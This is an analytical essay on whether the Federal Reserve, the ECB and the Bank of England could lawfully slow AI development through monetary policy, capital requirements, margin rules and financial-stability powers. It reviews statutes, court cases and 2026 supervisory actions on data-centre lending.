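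Republican senators objected that exercises like this were a first step towards discouraging loans to oil and gas companies. Pat Toomey, the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee until January 2023, had already complained about climate research at the regional Reserve Banks. In 2022 Sarah Bloom Raskin withdrew as a nominee for the Board after Joe Manchin, a Democrat from coal-producing West Virginia, opposed her over her views on financing fossil fuels. The Senate can therefore enforce a narrow reading of the mandate without going to court.

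Opposition also came from inside the Fed. Governor Christopher Waller said in May 2023 that climate change was real but did not pose a serious risk to large banks or to US financial stability. That October, the Fed and two other regulators nevertheless issued principles on how banks with more than $100 billion in assets should manage climate risk.

The Fed abandoned most of this work in 2025. On 17 January, three days before Trump returned to office, it left an international network of central banks that work on climate risk, saying the network's activities had spread beyond the Fed's statutory mandate. In October the three regulators withdrew their principles, saying existing standards already required banks to manage all material risks.

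No court had found the Fed's climate work unlawful, and the change of government may have done more than the law to end it. But when critics asked why the Bank of England was working on climate, it could cite a chancellor's letter. The Fed could cite only risks to banks, so once its leaders no longer thought those risks needed special treatment, they had no other reason to continue.

### What the Fed says about its mandate and AI

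Fed officials discuss AI mainly in terms of its effects on employment and inflation. In *AI: A Fed Policymaker's View*, a July 2025 speech, governor Lisa Cook said AI could create some jobs and eliminate others. She expected higher productivity to reduce inflationary pressure, but said a surge of investment might raise prices first. In his speech *AI And The Economy*, Fed vice chair Jefferson (2025) also examined AI in terms of the dual mandate.

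In *Innovation At The Speed Of AI*, Waller (2025) went further and argued for letting the technology spread. He compared AI with electricity and cars, which disrupted people's lives but raised living standards, and concluded that "we need to let this disruption occur" to get the benefits along with the costs. This was his own opinion, and section 2A does not commit the Fed to it.

Warsh, who became chairman in May 2026, is enthusiastic about AI and takes a strict view of the Fed's role. In his confirmation statement he said the Fed "must stay in its lane" and should not act as a "general-purpose agency". *Kevin Warsh's Fed Doctrine* (2026) summarises an earlier speech in which he criticised the Fed's work on climate and inclusion as an expansion beyond its remit. Having taken these positions, he would find it hard to defend a campaign against AI on safety grounds.

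In June, Warsh set up five task forces, including one on the effects of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026). Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* describes the AI task force's role as helping the FOMC understand how AI affects employment and prices. In July, Warsh told Congress that AI would probably make the United States richer and more productive, FedScoop reported.

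Warsh's August speech at Jackson Hole, the Fed's annual conference in Wyoming, came closer to giving a reason for tighter credit (Warsh, 2026, *In Our Time*). He attributed more than half of that year's growth in business investment to the AI build-out. He could not describe financial conditions as restrictive, because companies could borrow at rates only slightly above the government's and banks' lending standards were relatively easy. He also said AI could be "a new factor of production", alongside labour and capital, and asked what it would mean for workers.

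He set out three scenarios at a Fed conference in San Francisco on 16 November, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Warsh Says Super Intelligence Could Transform the US Economy*:

- Productivity rises and workers share the gains, so the economy grows quickly and stays close to full employment.
- The economy grows faster, but automation displaces workers who cannot easily find other jobs, and unemployment rises.
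- AI disappoints investors, share prices fall, and the economy slows.

In the last two scenarios, the Fed would usually lower interest rates if inflation allowed it, and cheaper credit would help AI companies keep building. In the first, the Fed could let the economy grow faster without raising rates as much as it otherwise would, because supply would be growing too. None of the three scenarios gives the Fed a reason to slow AI for its own sake.

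According to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh says emerging technologies to have 'significant impact'*, Warsh described the Fed's role as "neither advocacy nor opposition". He mentioned misuse of AI by "bad actors", and Asianet Newsable reports that he was thinking especially of threats to critical infrastructure. He did not mention inflation, and Rugaber contrasts this omission with the concerns of Warsh's colleagues. Their disagreement matters to AI companies because it affects interest rates, but both sides are arguing about how to meet the same goals.

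### Could the Fed adopt a new goal by itself?

Zaring and Zhang suggest that the Fed might avoid a lawsuit altogether if it took on a new mandate without Congress. The Fed reported only 83 cases between 2010 and 2020, while the Environmental Protection Agency appeared in 369 in a single appeals court. Banks rarely sue their supervisor, perhaps because they fear retaliation.

Courts have also been reluctant to interfere in monetary policy. In *Raichle* (1929), an investor complained that the New York Reserve Bank had restricted credit for share purchases through its interest rate and sales of securities. The court dismissed the case, writing that judicial review of such decisions would be "an unthinkable burden upon any banking system".

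Zaring and Zhang expected courts to defer less to the Fed if it moved into a new field, because companies outside banking would have a reason to sue. Their example was an energy company that lost access to credit, and an AI developer would be in the same position. State governments might also sue. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a new power of great economic and political significance. Zaring and Zhang thought this would be a serious obstacle if the Fed relied on a statute from 1913.

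The Fed would also have to follow the right procedure. It often supervises banks through guidance and confidential letters, but to adopt a binding new policy it must normally publish a proposal and let the public comment. It would then have to show that the policy was not arbitrary. If the Fed used a confidential letter to tell banks to stop lending to frontier developers, the policy could fail on procedural grounds alone.

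They saw little legal risk in the Fed running stress tests that credibly assessed whether banks could survive climate-related losses. But if the Fed designed repeated tests to discourage loans to energy companies because those companies damaged the planet, it would, in their view, be acting as a climate regulator. The same distinction would apply to an AI stress test.

The Fed could not copy the European and British bond schemes either. It normally buys government and government-backed securities, not corporate bonds. It supported corporate borrowing in the 2020 emergency under a special lending power, but Zaring and Zhang note that it tried not to favour particular companies. That power is for providing liquidity in a crisis, so the Fed could not use it to build a bond portfolio that left out AI companies.

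Zaring and Zhang also doubted that new mandates would be good policy. They used a simple model in which the central bank tries to minimise a loss, L:

L = (y − yₑ)² + β(π − πₜ)²

Here y is output and yₑ is the output the economy can sustain. Inflation is π, the inflation target is πₜ, and β measures how much the bank cares about missing that target. A higher interest rate lowers output, which lowers inflation. Because the bank has one interest rate and two goals, it usually cannot reduce L to zero, which illustrates Tinbergen's rule about instruments and targets.

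Suppose that β is 1, that inflation would be two percentage points above target if output were at its sustainable level, and that each percentage point of lost output lowers inflation by half a point. The bank does best by holding output 0.8% below its sustainable level, which leaves inflation 1.6 points above target and makes L 3.2. Now suppose the bank must also slow AI, and can do so only with an interest rate high enough to hold output 3% below its sustainable level. Inflation falls to half a point above target, but L rises to 9.25, so the bank does almost three times worse on its original goals, as measured by L.

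The numbers are invented and the model is crude. Zaring and Zhang acknowledge that economists have long disputed the trade-off between employment and inflation, and that Congress could reduce the problem by ranking the goals. They advised giving each task to the agency closest to it. For AI, that would favour an agency that can inspect models over one that can change interest rates.

Christina Skinner, another legal scholar at Wharton, also reads the Fed's powers narrowly. In *Central Bank Activism* (2021), which Zaring and Zhang quote, she contrasts the Fed with the ECB and the Bank of England, whose secondary mandates refer them to government goals. In *Central Banks and Climate Change* (2021), she warns that the Fed could damage democratic values by bypassing Congress and deterring banks from lending to high-carbon borrowers. Her objection would apply even to a wise policy, because it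 concerns who makes the policy.

Others think the Fed's existing powers reach further. Kern Alexander, who co-wrote the 2020 analysis of the ECB's mandate for the European Parliament, argued in a 2014 report that the international Basel III rules on bank capital already allowed supervisors to address systemic environmental risks. The Fed applies an American version of those rules. Campaign groups such as Public Citizen have argued that protecting banks and the financial system from climate risk is part of the Fed's job. Graham Steele, later a Treasury official, proposed including climate shocks in stress tests and has argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to financial regulation.

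These replies are persuasive, within limits, since a bank can lose money on a flooded house whether or not a statute mentions climate. But they only broaden the range of risks that supervisors may consider, without adding to the goals supervisors may pursue.

### "Undue use" of bank credit

Some of the Fed's older statutes come closer to giving it power over particular kinds of lending. In February 1929, when banks were lending heavily to people buying shares, the Federal Reserve warned that a bank had no reasonable claim to Reserve Bank credit to make speculative loans. But it said it did not want to interfere with banks' lending practices as long as they did not involve the Reserve Banks.

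The warning did not prevent the crash that October. In 1932 senators considered a bill that would have barred banks from using Reserve Bank credit to finance most investments in securities. The Banking Act of 1933 instead added a clause to section 4 of the Federal Reserve Act that gave the Fed discretion. *Provision Authorizing Federal Reserve Board to Suspend Member Banks* reproduces the clause.

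Each Reserve Bank must keep itself informed about its member banks' loans and check whether "undue use is being made of bank credit" for speculation in "securities, real estate, or commodities", or for "any other purpose inconsistent with the maintenance ...". The Reserve Bank must consider this information when it decides whether to lend to a bank. If the Board finds that a bank is making undue use of credit, it may suspend the bank from borrowing from the Fed, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

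The clause was still in the U.S. Code in July 2026, but the Board does not appear to have suspended any bank under it. The Fed came closer to steering credit in September 1966, when it was worried about inflation and asked banks to slow the growth of their business loans. It said it expected banks that borrowed from the Reserve Banks to cooperate, and it dropped the request by the end of the year. This is a useful precedent for discouraging one broad type of lending, but the Fed wanted to control inflation, not to limit what borrowers did with the money.

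The clause's wording could cover some AI lending. A data centre that a developer builds before signing any tenants is a speculative property investment in the ordinary sense. Other AI loans might fall under the general phrase at the end of the clause if banks made them with too little regard for repayment.

The general phrase still refers to "sound credit conditions". Courts often read general words at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before them, and all three examples in this list concern speculation. A loan that a profitable developer can easily repay would not become "undue" just because the developer's next model might be dangerous. The clause would therefore support action against reckless lending, which the Fed would have to show bank by bank.

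The penalty is also weak. Banks get most of their money from depositors and markets, and in normal times they borrow relatively little from the Fed. A suspension would worry a bank that feared a sudden loss of deposits, but it would not prohibit any loans. Bond investors and private credit funds do not depend on Reserve Bank lending.

*Arguments in the Negative*, from the old debate over stock market credit, also pointed out that even if a borrower uses money for an approved purpose, whoever receives it next can spend it on anything. A bank today could borrow from the Fed against its mortgages and use its deposits to fund a data centre. Because the Fed could not trace its own dollars to an AI project, it would have to judge the bank's whole loan book, which the clause allows.

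### Margin rules

Congress gave the Board a more specific power in section 7 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The Board sets rules to prevent "the excessive use of credit for the purchase or carrying of securities". These margin rules limit the fraction of a share's price that an investor may borrow using the share as collateral. Some legislators had wanted to give this power to the securities regulator, but supporters of the Fed argued that control of credit belonged with the central bank.

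The Board changed the requirement often between 1934 and 1974. In 1946 it raised the margin to 100%, so investors had to pay for shares entirely with their own money. Since 1974 the initial margin has been 50%, so an investor with $10,000 can buy shares worth $20,000. At 80%, the same investor could buy only $12,500 worth.

Section 7 lets the Board set higher margins for particular classes of securities, so the Board could in principle apply a stricter rule to the shares of listed AI companies. If fewer people could buy those shares with borrowed money, prices might fall and the companies would raise less from new shares. But investors paying cash could keep buying, and others could make similar bets with options.

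The rules would not cover most AI borrowing, because a company that takes out a loan to build a data centre or buy chips is not buying securities. They could cover a company that borrowed against its AI shares to buy more of them, which might matter for some of the industry's circular financing. In 1986 the Board applied the rules to certain takeovers in which a shell company issued bonds to pay for its target's shares. The Board was willing to look past the form of a transaction, but the borrowed money still had to be used to buy shares.

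The purpose of the power is also limited. The Board could raise margins on AI shares if it found that investors were using too much credit to buy them, but not on the grounds that the companies were training models too quickly. A court would probably ask why the rule did not cover other shares with similar levels of borrowing. The Credit Control Act of 1969 let the president authorise the Fed to restrict any kind of credit to control inflation, as Jimmy Carter did in 1980. It would have covered AI loans directly, but it expired in 1982.

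## Could financial stability powers slow AI indirectly?

Supervisors in the EU, the UK and the US can protect banks and the financial system from bad AI debt without relying on a secondary objective. If they made banks hold more capital against AI loans, AI credit would become more expensive, whatever the supervisors thought about the pace of AI development.

The financial risk limits what a supervisor can justify. Suppose a bank has $20 billion of data-centre loans, and its supervisor thinks a severe slump would wipe out 15% of their value, or $3 billion. If the bank's capital requirement is 13%, it has $2.6 billion of capital behind the loans. The supervisor could defend raising the requirement to 15%, and perhaps a little higher so that the bank would still have capital left after the slump. It could not defend a 40% requirement on the grounds that fewer data centres would be built.

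### What a higher requirement would cost the borrower

The Bank of England is lowering its benchmark capital requirement for UK banks to 13% in 2027, according to Eastern Eye's *Bank of England warns AI bubble risk could trigger sharp tech correction*. At that level, a bank making a $1 billion loan with a risk weight of 100% needs $130 million of its owners' money. If the supervisor raises the risk weight to 150%, the bank needs $65 million more, for a total of $195 million (13% of $1.5 billion).

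If owners expect a return eight percentage points above what the bank's lenders receive, the extra $65 million costs the bank $5.2 million a year, which it can recover by adding 0.52 percentage points to the loan's interest rate. The increase would probably be smaller, because a bank with more capital is safer and its investors may accept lower returns.

An increase of this size is realistic because the Basel standards, the international rules on bank capital, already give a 150% weight to many loans for building commercial property.

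A surcharge of half a percentage point matters little to a company that expects high returns. If a developer expects a data centre to earn 12% a year and borrows 60% of the cost, the surcharge would reduce its return on the whole project by about 0.3 points. Some riskier AI companies already pay far more to borrow. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Marsh Lobbies Fed to Cut Bank Capital Rules on AI-Backed Loans* (2026) also carried a headline in which the chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, said he could beat 15% bond yields with new capital.

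Events in 2026 offer a rough test. According to the Bank of England, the war in the Middle East had raised the yield on ten-year US government bonds by 0.47 percentage points by late March, close to the increase in the example. Yet the Bank reported in July that hyperscalers had issued more bonds in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Since December, analysts' forecasts of their investment in 2028 had risen from under $600 billion to over $1 trillion. Bond yields had fallen back somewhat by July and the companies' earnings were strong, so this does not prove that borrowing costs have no effect. But it suggests that optimism about AI can easily outweigh a half-point rise in borrowing costs.

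The surcharge would also not apply to much of the spending. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, and said companies would raise about half of that externally, mostly as debt. Even if banks subject to the higher risk weight supplied half of the external funding, the surcharge would affect only a quarter of the total. Averaged over all the spending, it would add 0.13 percentage points.

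That share could grow. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the ECB's Sintra conference, Breeden (2026) said large technology companies had so far paid for most AI infrastructure from cash flow and equity, but that debt was rising rapidly. The hyperscalers' free cash flow (the cash left after investment) is falling, so they will depend more on lenders.

### Why lending might move elsewhere

In 2013, US regulators issued guidance to restrain lending to companies that already had a lot of debt. Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the New York Fed, found that the banks under the closest supervision cut these loans. Non-bank lenders made more of them and borrowed more from banks. The guidance made the banks' loan books safer, but borrowers could still get credit and some of the risk may have returned to the banks.

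The same could happen with AI. Banks already transfer part of the risk on data-centre loans to other investors, often without selling the loans. In November, 24/7 Wall St., relaying a post on X, reported that the insurance broker Marsh was lobbying US regulators to require less capital for loans with credit insurance. It also reported that Barclays wanted such insurance for more than $10 billion of data-centre debt. If the report is right, capital requirements influence how banks lend to AI projects, and a bank might use insurance to avoid a surcharge while the borrower still got its money.

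### The EU's systemic risk buffer

In the EU, the most precise tool is the sectoral systemic risk buffer in Article 133 of the Capital Requirements Directive, which requires banks to hold extra capital against a particular category of loans. National authorities set it, and under the SSM Regulation the ECB can raise it for euro area banks.

The authority must identify a systemic risk, meaning a risk of disruption that could seriously harm the financial system and the real economy in its country. It can then apply the buffer to one of four broad categories, such as loans to companies, or to a subset of that category. Under European Banking Authority guidelines, it can define the subset partly by the borrower's economic activity, so a buffer on loans to data-centre companies is conceivable.

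The guidelines also require the authority to show that the subset matters to the financial system, given its size, riskiness and links with other parts of the system. Size would weaken the case, because data centres made up only 1.2% to 1.3% of euro area banks' corporate exposures, as Canepa and Koranyi reported in November 2026 in *Euro zone banks' data centre exposure small but growing, ECB says*. Claudia Buch, the ECB's top supervisor, said just 12 banks had material exposure to AI-related private credit. The authority would therefore have to rely instead on how fast the lending was growing and how closely AI companies depend on one another.

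On the $1 billion loan, a 3% buffer would require $30 million more capital and add 0.24 percentage points to the interest rate. Above 3%, the national authority must ask the European Commission for an opinion, and above 5% it needs the Commission's permission. A buffer of 6.5% would match the $65 million in the earlier example. Denmark introduced a higher one, of 7%, on lending to property companies in 2024.

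But the buffer could not single out the main American developers. Article 133 allows a country to set a sectoral buffer on loans to borrowers at home, or in another member state that has set its own sectoral buffer. An authority can also impose a buffer on exposures outside the EU, but the directive does not appear to let it target one industry there. A French sectoral buffer could therefore make a data centre near Paris more expensive to finance without affecting French banks' loans for one in Texas.

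The authority must review the buffer at least every two years, and may not use it for a risk that other buffers already cover. These rules would make it hard to keep the buffer in place after the financial danger had passed.

### A UK capital charge or supervisory expectation

The PRA sets capital requirements bank by bank, and it already raises a bank's requirement if too many of its loans depend on one industry. It could do so for a bank that had lent heavily to AI companies, for that reason alone, without a new rule or an order from the Treasury. Because the increase would depend on how concentrated the bank's lending was, a bank with few AI loans could go on making them.

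The PRA could impose a charge on all banks by changing its rules, perhaps after a recommendation from the FPC. The FPC can also raise the countercyclical capital buffer, which banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones. The buffer covers all of a bank's UK lending, so raising it by one percentage point would require £10 million more capital for a £1 billion loan with a 100% risk weight, whether the borrower was a data centre or a supermarket. The FPC kept the buffer at 2% in March and July.

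The PRA could also publish a supervisory expectation, which describes what it thinks a well-run bank should do. For AI, it might expect banks to:

- add up their exposure to each AI company, including leases, guarantees and loans to its suppliers;
- limit their total lending to data centres;
- test what would happen if a large tenant left or if chips lost their value early.

A bank that ignores an expectation risks a formal requirement later, even though the expectation isn't binding. An expectation might slow lending more than a small capital charge would, because a bank that has reached its limit stops lending. But the bank could stay within the limit by selling existing loans to make room for new ones.

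### Section 165 in the United States

Section 165 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires the Fed to set stricter standards for the largest banks than for smaller ones. The stricter standards apply to banking groups with at least $250 billion in assets, and the Fed can extend them to groups above $100 billion. They are meant to prevent or mitigate risks to US financial stability from the failure, distress or activities of large financial institutions.

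The Fed could use section 165 in three ways:

- Capital. It could propose a higher requirement for AI loans at the largest banks, and would have to let the public comment before adopting it.
- Stress tests. It could include a collapse in AI investment in its annual test. A bank that lost more in the test would usually have to hold more capital the following year.
- Concentration limits. Section 165 generally stops a large bank's exposure to any one company from exceeding 25% of its capital, and the Fed can lower that limit if financial stability requires it.

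The limit on a bank's exposure to one company is the closest thing in US law to a cap on AI lending. A bank with $200 billion of capital can lend one company up to 25% of that, or $50 billion. A 15% limit, which the Fed already applies to exposures between the very largest banks, would reduce this to $30 billion. But the limit applies to each borrower separately, so a bank could lend the full amount to several AI companies.

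Section 165 can also cover non-bank financial companies that a council of US regulators has designated for supervision by the Fed. AI developers aren't financial companies, so the council could not designate them. It might designate a large private credit firm, but it would need strong evidence. In 2016 a federal court overturned the council's designation of the insurer MetLife, partly because the council had not considered the costs.

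### What the authorities did in 2026

By the end of November 2026, authorities in the three systems had asked questions and issued warnings, but none appears to have set a lending limit for AI.

In February the ECB was asking a few banks for details of their lending to data centres, according to The Business Times' *ECB steps up scrutiny of European banks’ AI industry exposure*. At least one lender took this as a signal to be cautious. By November the ECB was considering on-site inspections of how banks estimated cash flows, valued collateral and provided for defaults on these loans, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Considers Review of Banks’ Data Center Lending Risks* (2026). One source in Interfax's *ЕЦБ рассматривает возможность проверки банковского кредитования дата-центров* expected the review to be smaller than the ECB's earlier review of high-risk corporate loans, which had soured its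 relations with banks.

The Bank of England focused on the links between AI companies and their lenders. In its November report, it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress could spread more easily between parts of the financial system. It still went ahead with its general cut in bank capital requirements.

In the US, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, warned on 13 November about credit risks to banks from the AI infrastructure boom. Its concerns were opaque funding, hardware that quickly loses value and opposition to data-centre projects (Hill, 2026, *OCC Flags Credit Risks For Banks In AI Infrastructure Boom*). Nine days earlier, the OCC had published a framework for examining banks' own use of AI, but the framework imposed no new requirements, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI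 Supervisory Framework* (2026).

Banks set the actual limits. The Business Times' *Hong Kong data centre loan sale shows banks limiting sector exposure* reported that Crédit Agricole had reached its own cap on data-centre lending and wanted to sell part of a loan. JPMorgan and MUFG spent months trying to distribute parts of a $38 billion loan package for data centres linked to Oracle, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*. Some banks reportedly offered such loans to non-banks at a discount. Ordinary risk limits can therefore slow AI lending when projects become large enough, at least until banks find buyers for the loans.

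Direct controls on AI also affected credit. The Business Times' *US chip restrictions could slow AI financing, cloud Singapore banks’ loan growth* reported that analysts expected Singapore's banks to scale back data-centre lending after the US restricted exports of advanced chips. The Singapore bank OCBC said that less than half a per cent of its financing was for AI-related training. A surcharge on all data-centre loans at such a bank would fall almost entirely on other uses.

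### Does a warning about AI models widen the mandate?

Andrew Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In that role, he wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 31 August about frontier AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) says he considered cyber risk the most immediate concern, because the models could change the speed, scale and economics of attacks.

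Bailey asked governments to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment" as a priority, according to the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). He also asked financial firms to improve their ability to recover from attacks. The FSB said it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". In September, Bailey argued for strong testing of AI models, according to Dünya's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı*. In November, he called for cross-border testing.

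These requests fall within the existing stability mandate. A cyber attack can disrupt payments, so a financial authority has good reason to warn about tools that make attacks easier. Bailey left decisions about models to governments, and the FSB cannot bind its members.

His argument could still support delaying a model's release. Breeden said in Sintra that banks, their technology suppliers and national infrastructure all needed to fix software vulnerabilities quickly. If a developer held back a model for three months to give them time to do this, the financial system would be safer. This would link financial stability to the pace of AI more directly than any capital charge does. But the argument would justify a delay only long enough to fix the weaknesses, and Breeden noted that openly available models might be four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones.

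Financial authorities also lack a general power to order such a delay. The UK's regime for critical third parties comes closest. The Treasury can designate a company whose services are so important to financial firms that its failure could threaten stability, and regulators can then set rules for those services. If banks depended on one developer's model, regulators could require the developer to test its resilience and report incidents. They could not use those rules to control what the developer trained for other customers.

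### When the stated purpose hides another

Officials who wanted to slow AI might describe a measure as protection for banks. In EU law this could be a misuse of powers, which is a ground for annulling a decision. The challenger needs objective, relevant and consistent evidence that the authority acted mainly for a purpose other than the one it stated. Such evidence is hard to find, but in *Giuffrida* (1976) the Court of Justice annulled an appointment because the Council had organised a recruitment competition solely to promote one official. A bank would normally challenge a national systemic risk buffer in its own country's courts, which could refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice.

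British courts have ruled on cases where a public body had two purposes at once. Westminster's council had built lavatories beneath a busy street, with a passage that pedestrians could use to cross, and a railway company complained that the council had no power to build a subway. In 1905 the House of Lords allowed it because the council had mainly wanted to provide lavatories. In 1986, however, the High Court ruled against a London education authority that had paid for an advertising campaign. The authority could lawfully inform the public, but it also wanted to win people over to its view on government spending limits, and that aim had materially influenced its decision.

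An official who would have raised capital requirements anyway would probably be acting lawfully under either approach, even if they were pleased that AI might slow down as a result, but an official who set them higher in order to slow AI would not.

In *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected the commerce secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. He had said the question would help enforce voting rights law, but the court found this reason contrived and sent the decision back to his department. The court also said that an agency may have political motives as well as its stated reasons, so a challenger would need to show more than a regulator's dislike of AI.

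Pressuring banks carries a further risk in the US. In *NRA v Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had pushed insurers and banks to cut ties with the group because it supported gun rights. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed, holding that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech. An AI developer could use this argument if regulators had targeted its opinions, but not if its loans were simply too risky.

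The OCC has opposed efforts to cut lawful industries off from banking. Its *US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Releases Preliminary Findings* (2025) reports that the nine largest national banks restricted services to sectors such as oil, coal and firearms between 2020 and 2023. The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, promised to end attempts to "weaponize finance", whether by banks or regulators. Winston & Strawn's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings From Debanking Investigation* (2025) notes that the findings did not mention pressure from regulators, although President Trump had accused regulators of it in his executive order on the subject. A US regulator who discouraged AI loans for any reason other than credit risk would defy this policy.

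In all three systems, a court would compare the authority's explanation with its internal papers and with the timing and size of the measure. A surcharge far above the staff's estimate of what banks needed, announced a week after a minister demanded a slowdown, would be hard to defend.

Informal pressure is harder to challenge. The lender that took the ECB's questions as a call for caution received no order. A developer that lost a loan after such a conversation might never learn why, and would have no published decision to contest in court.
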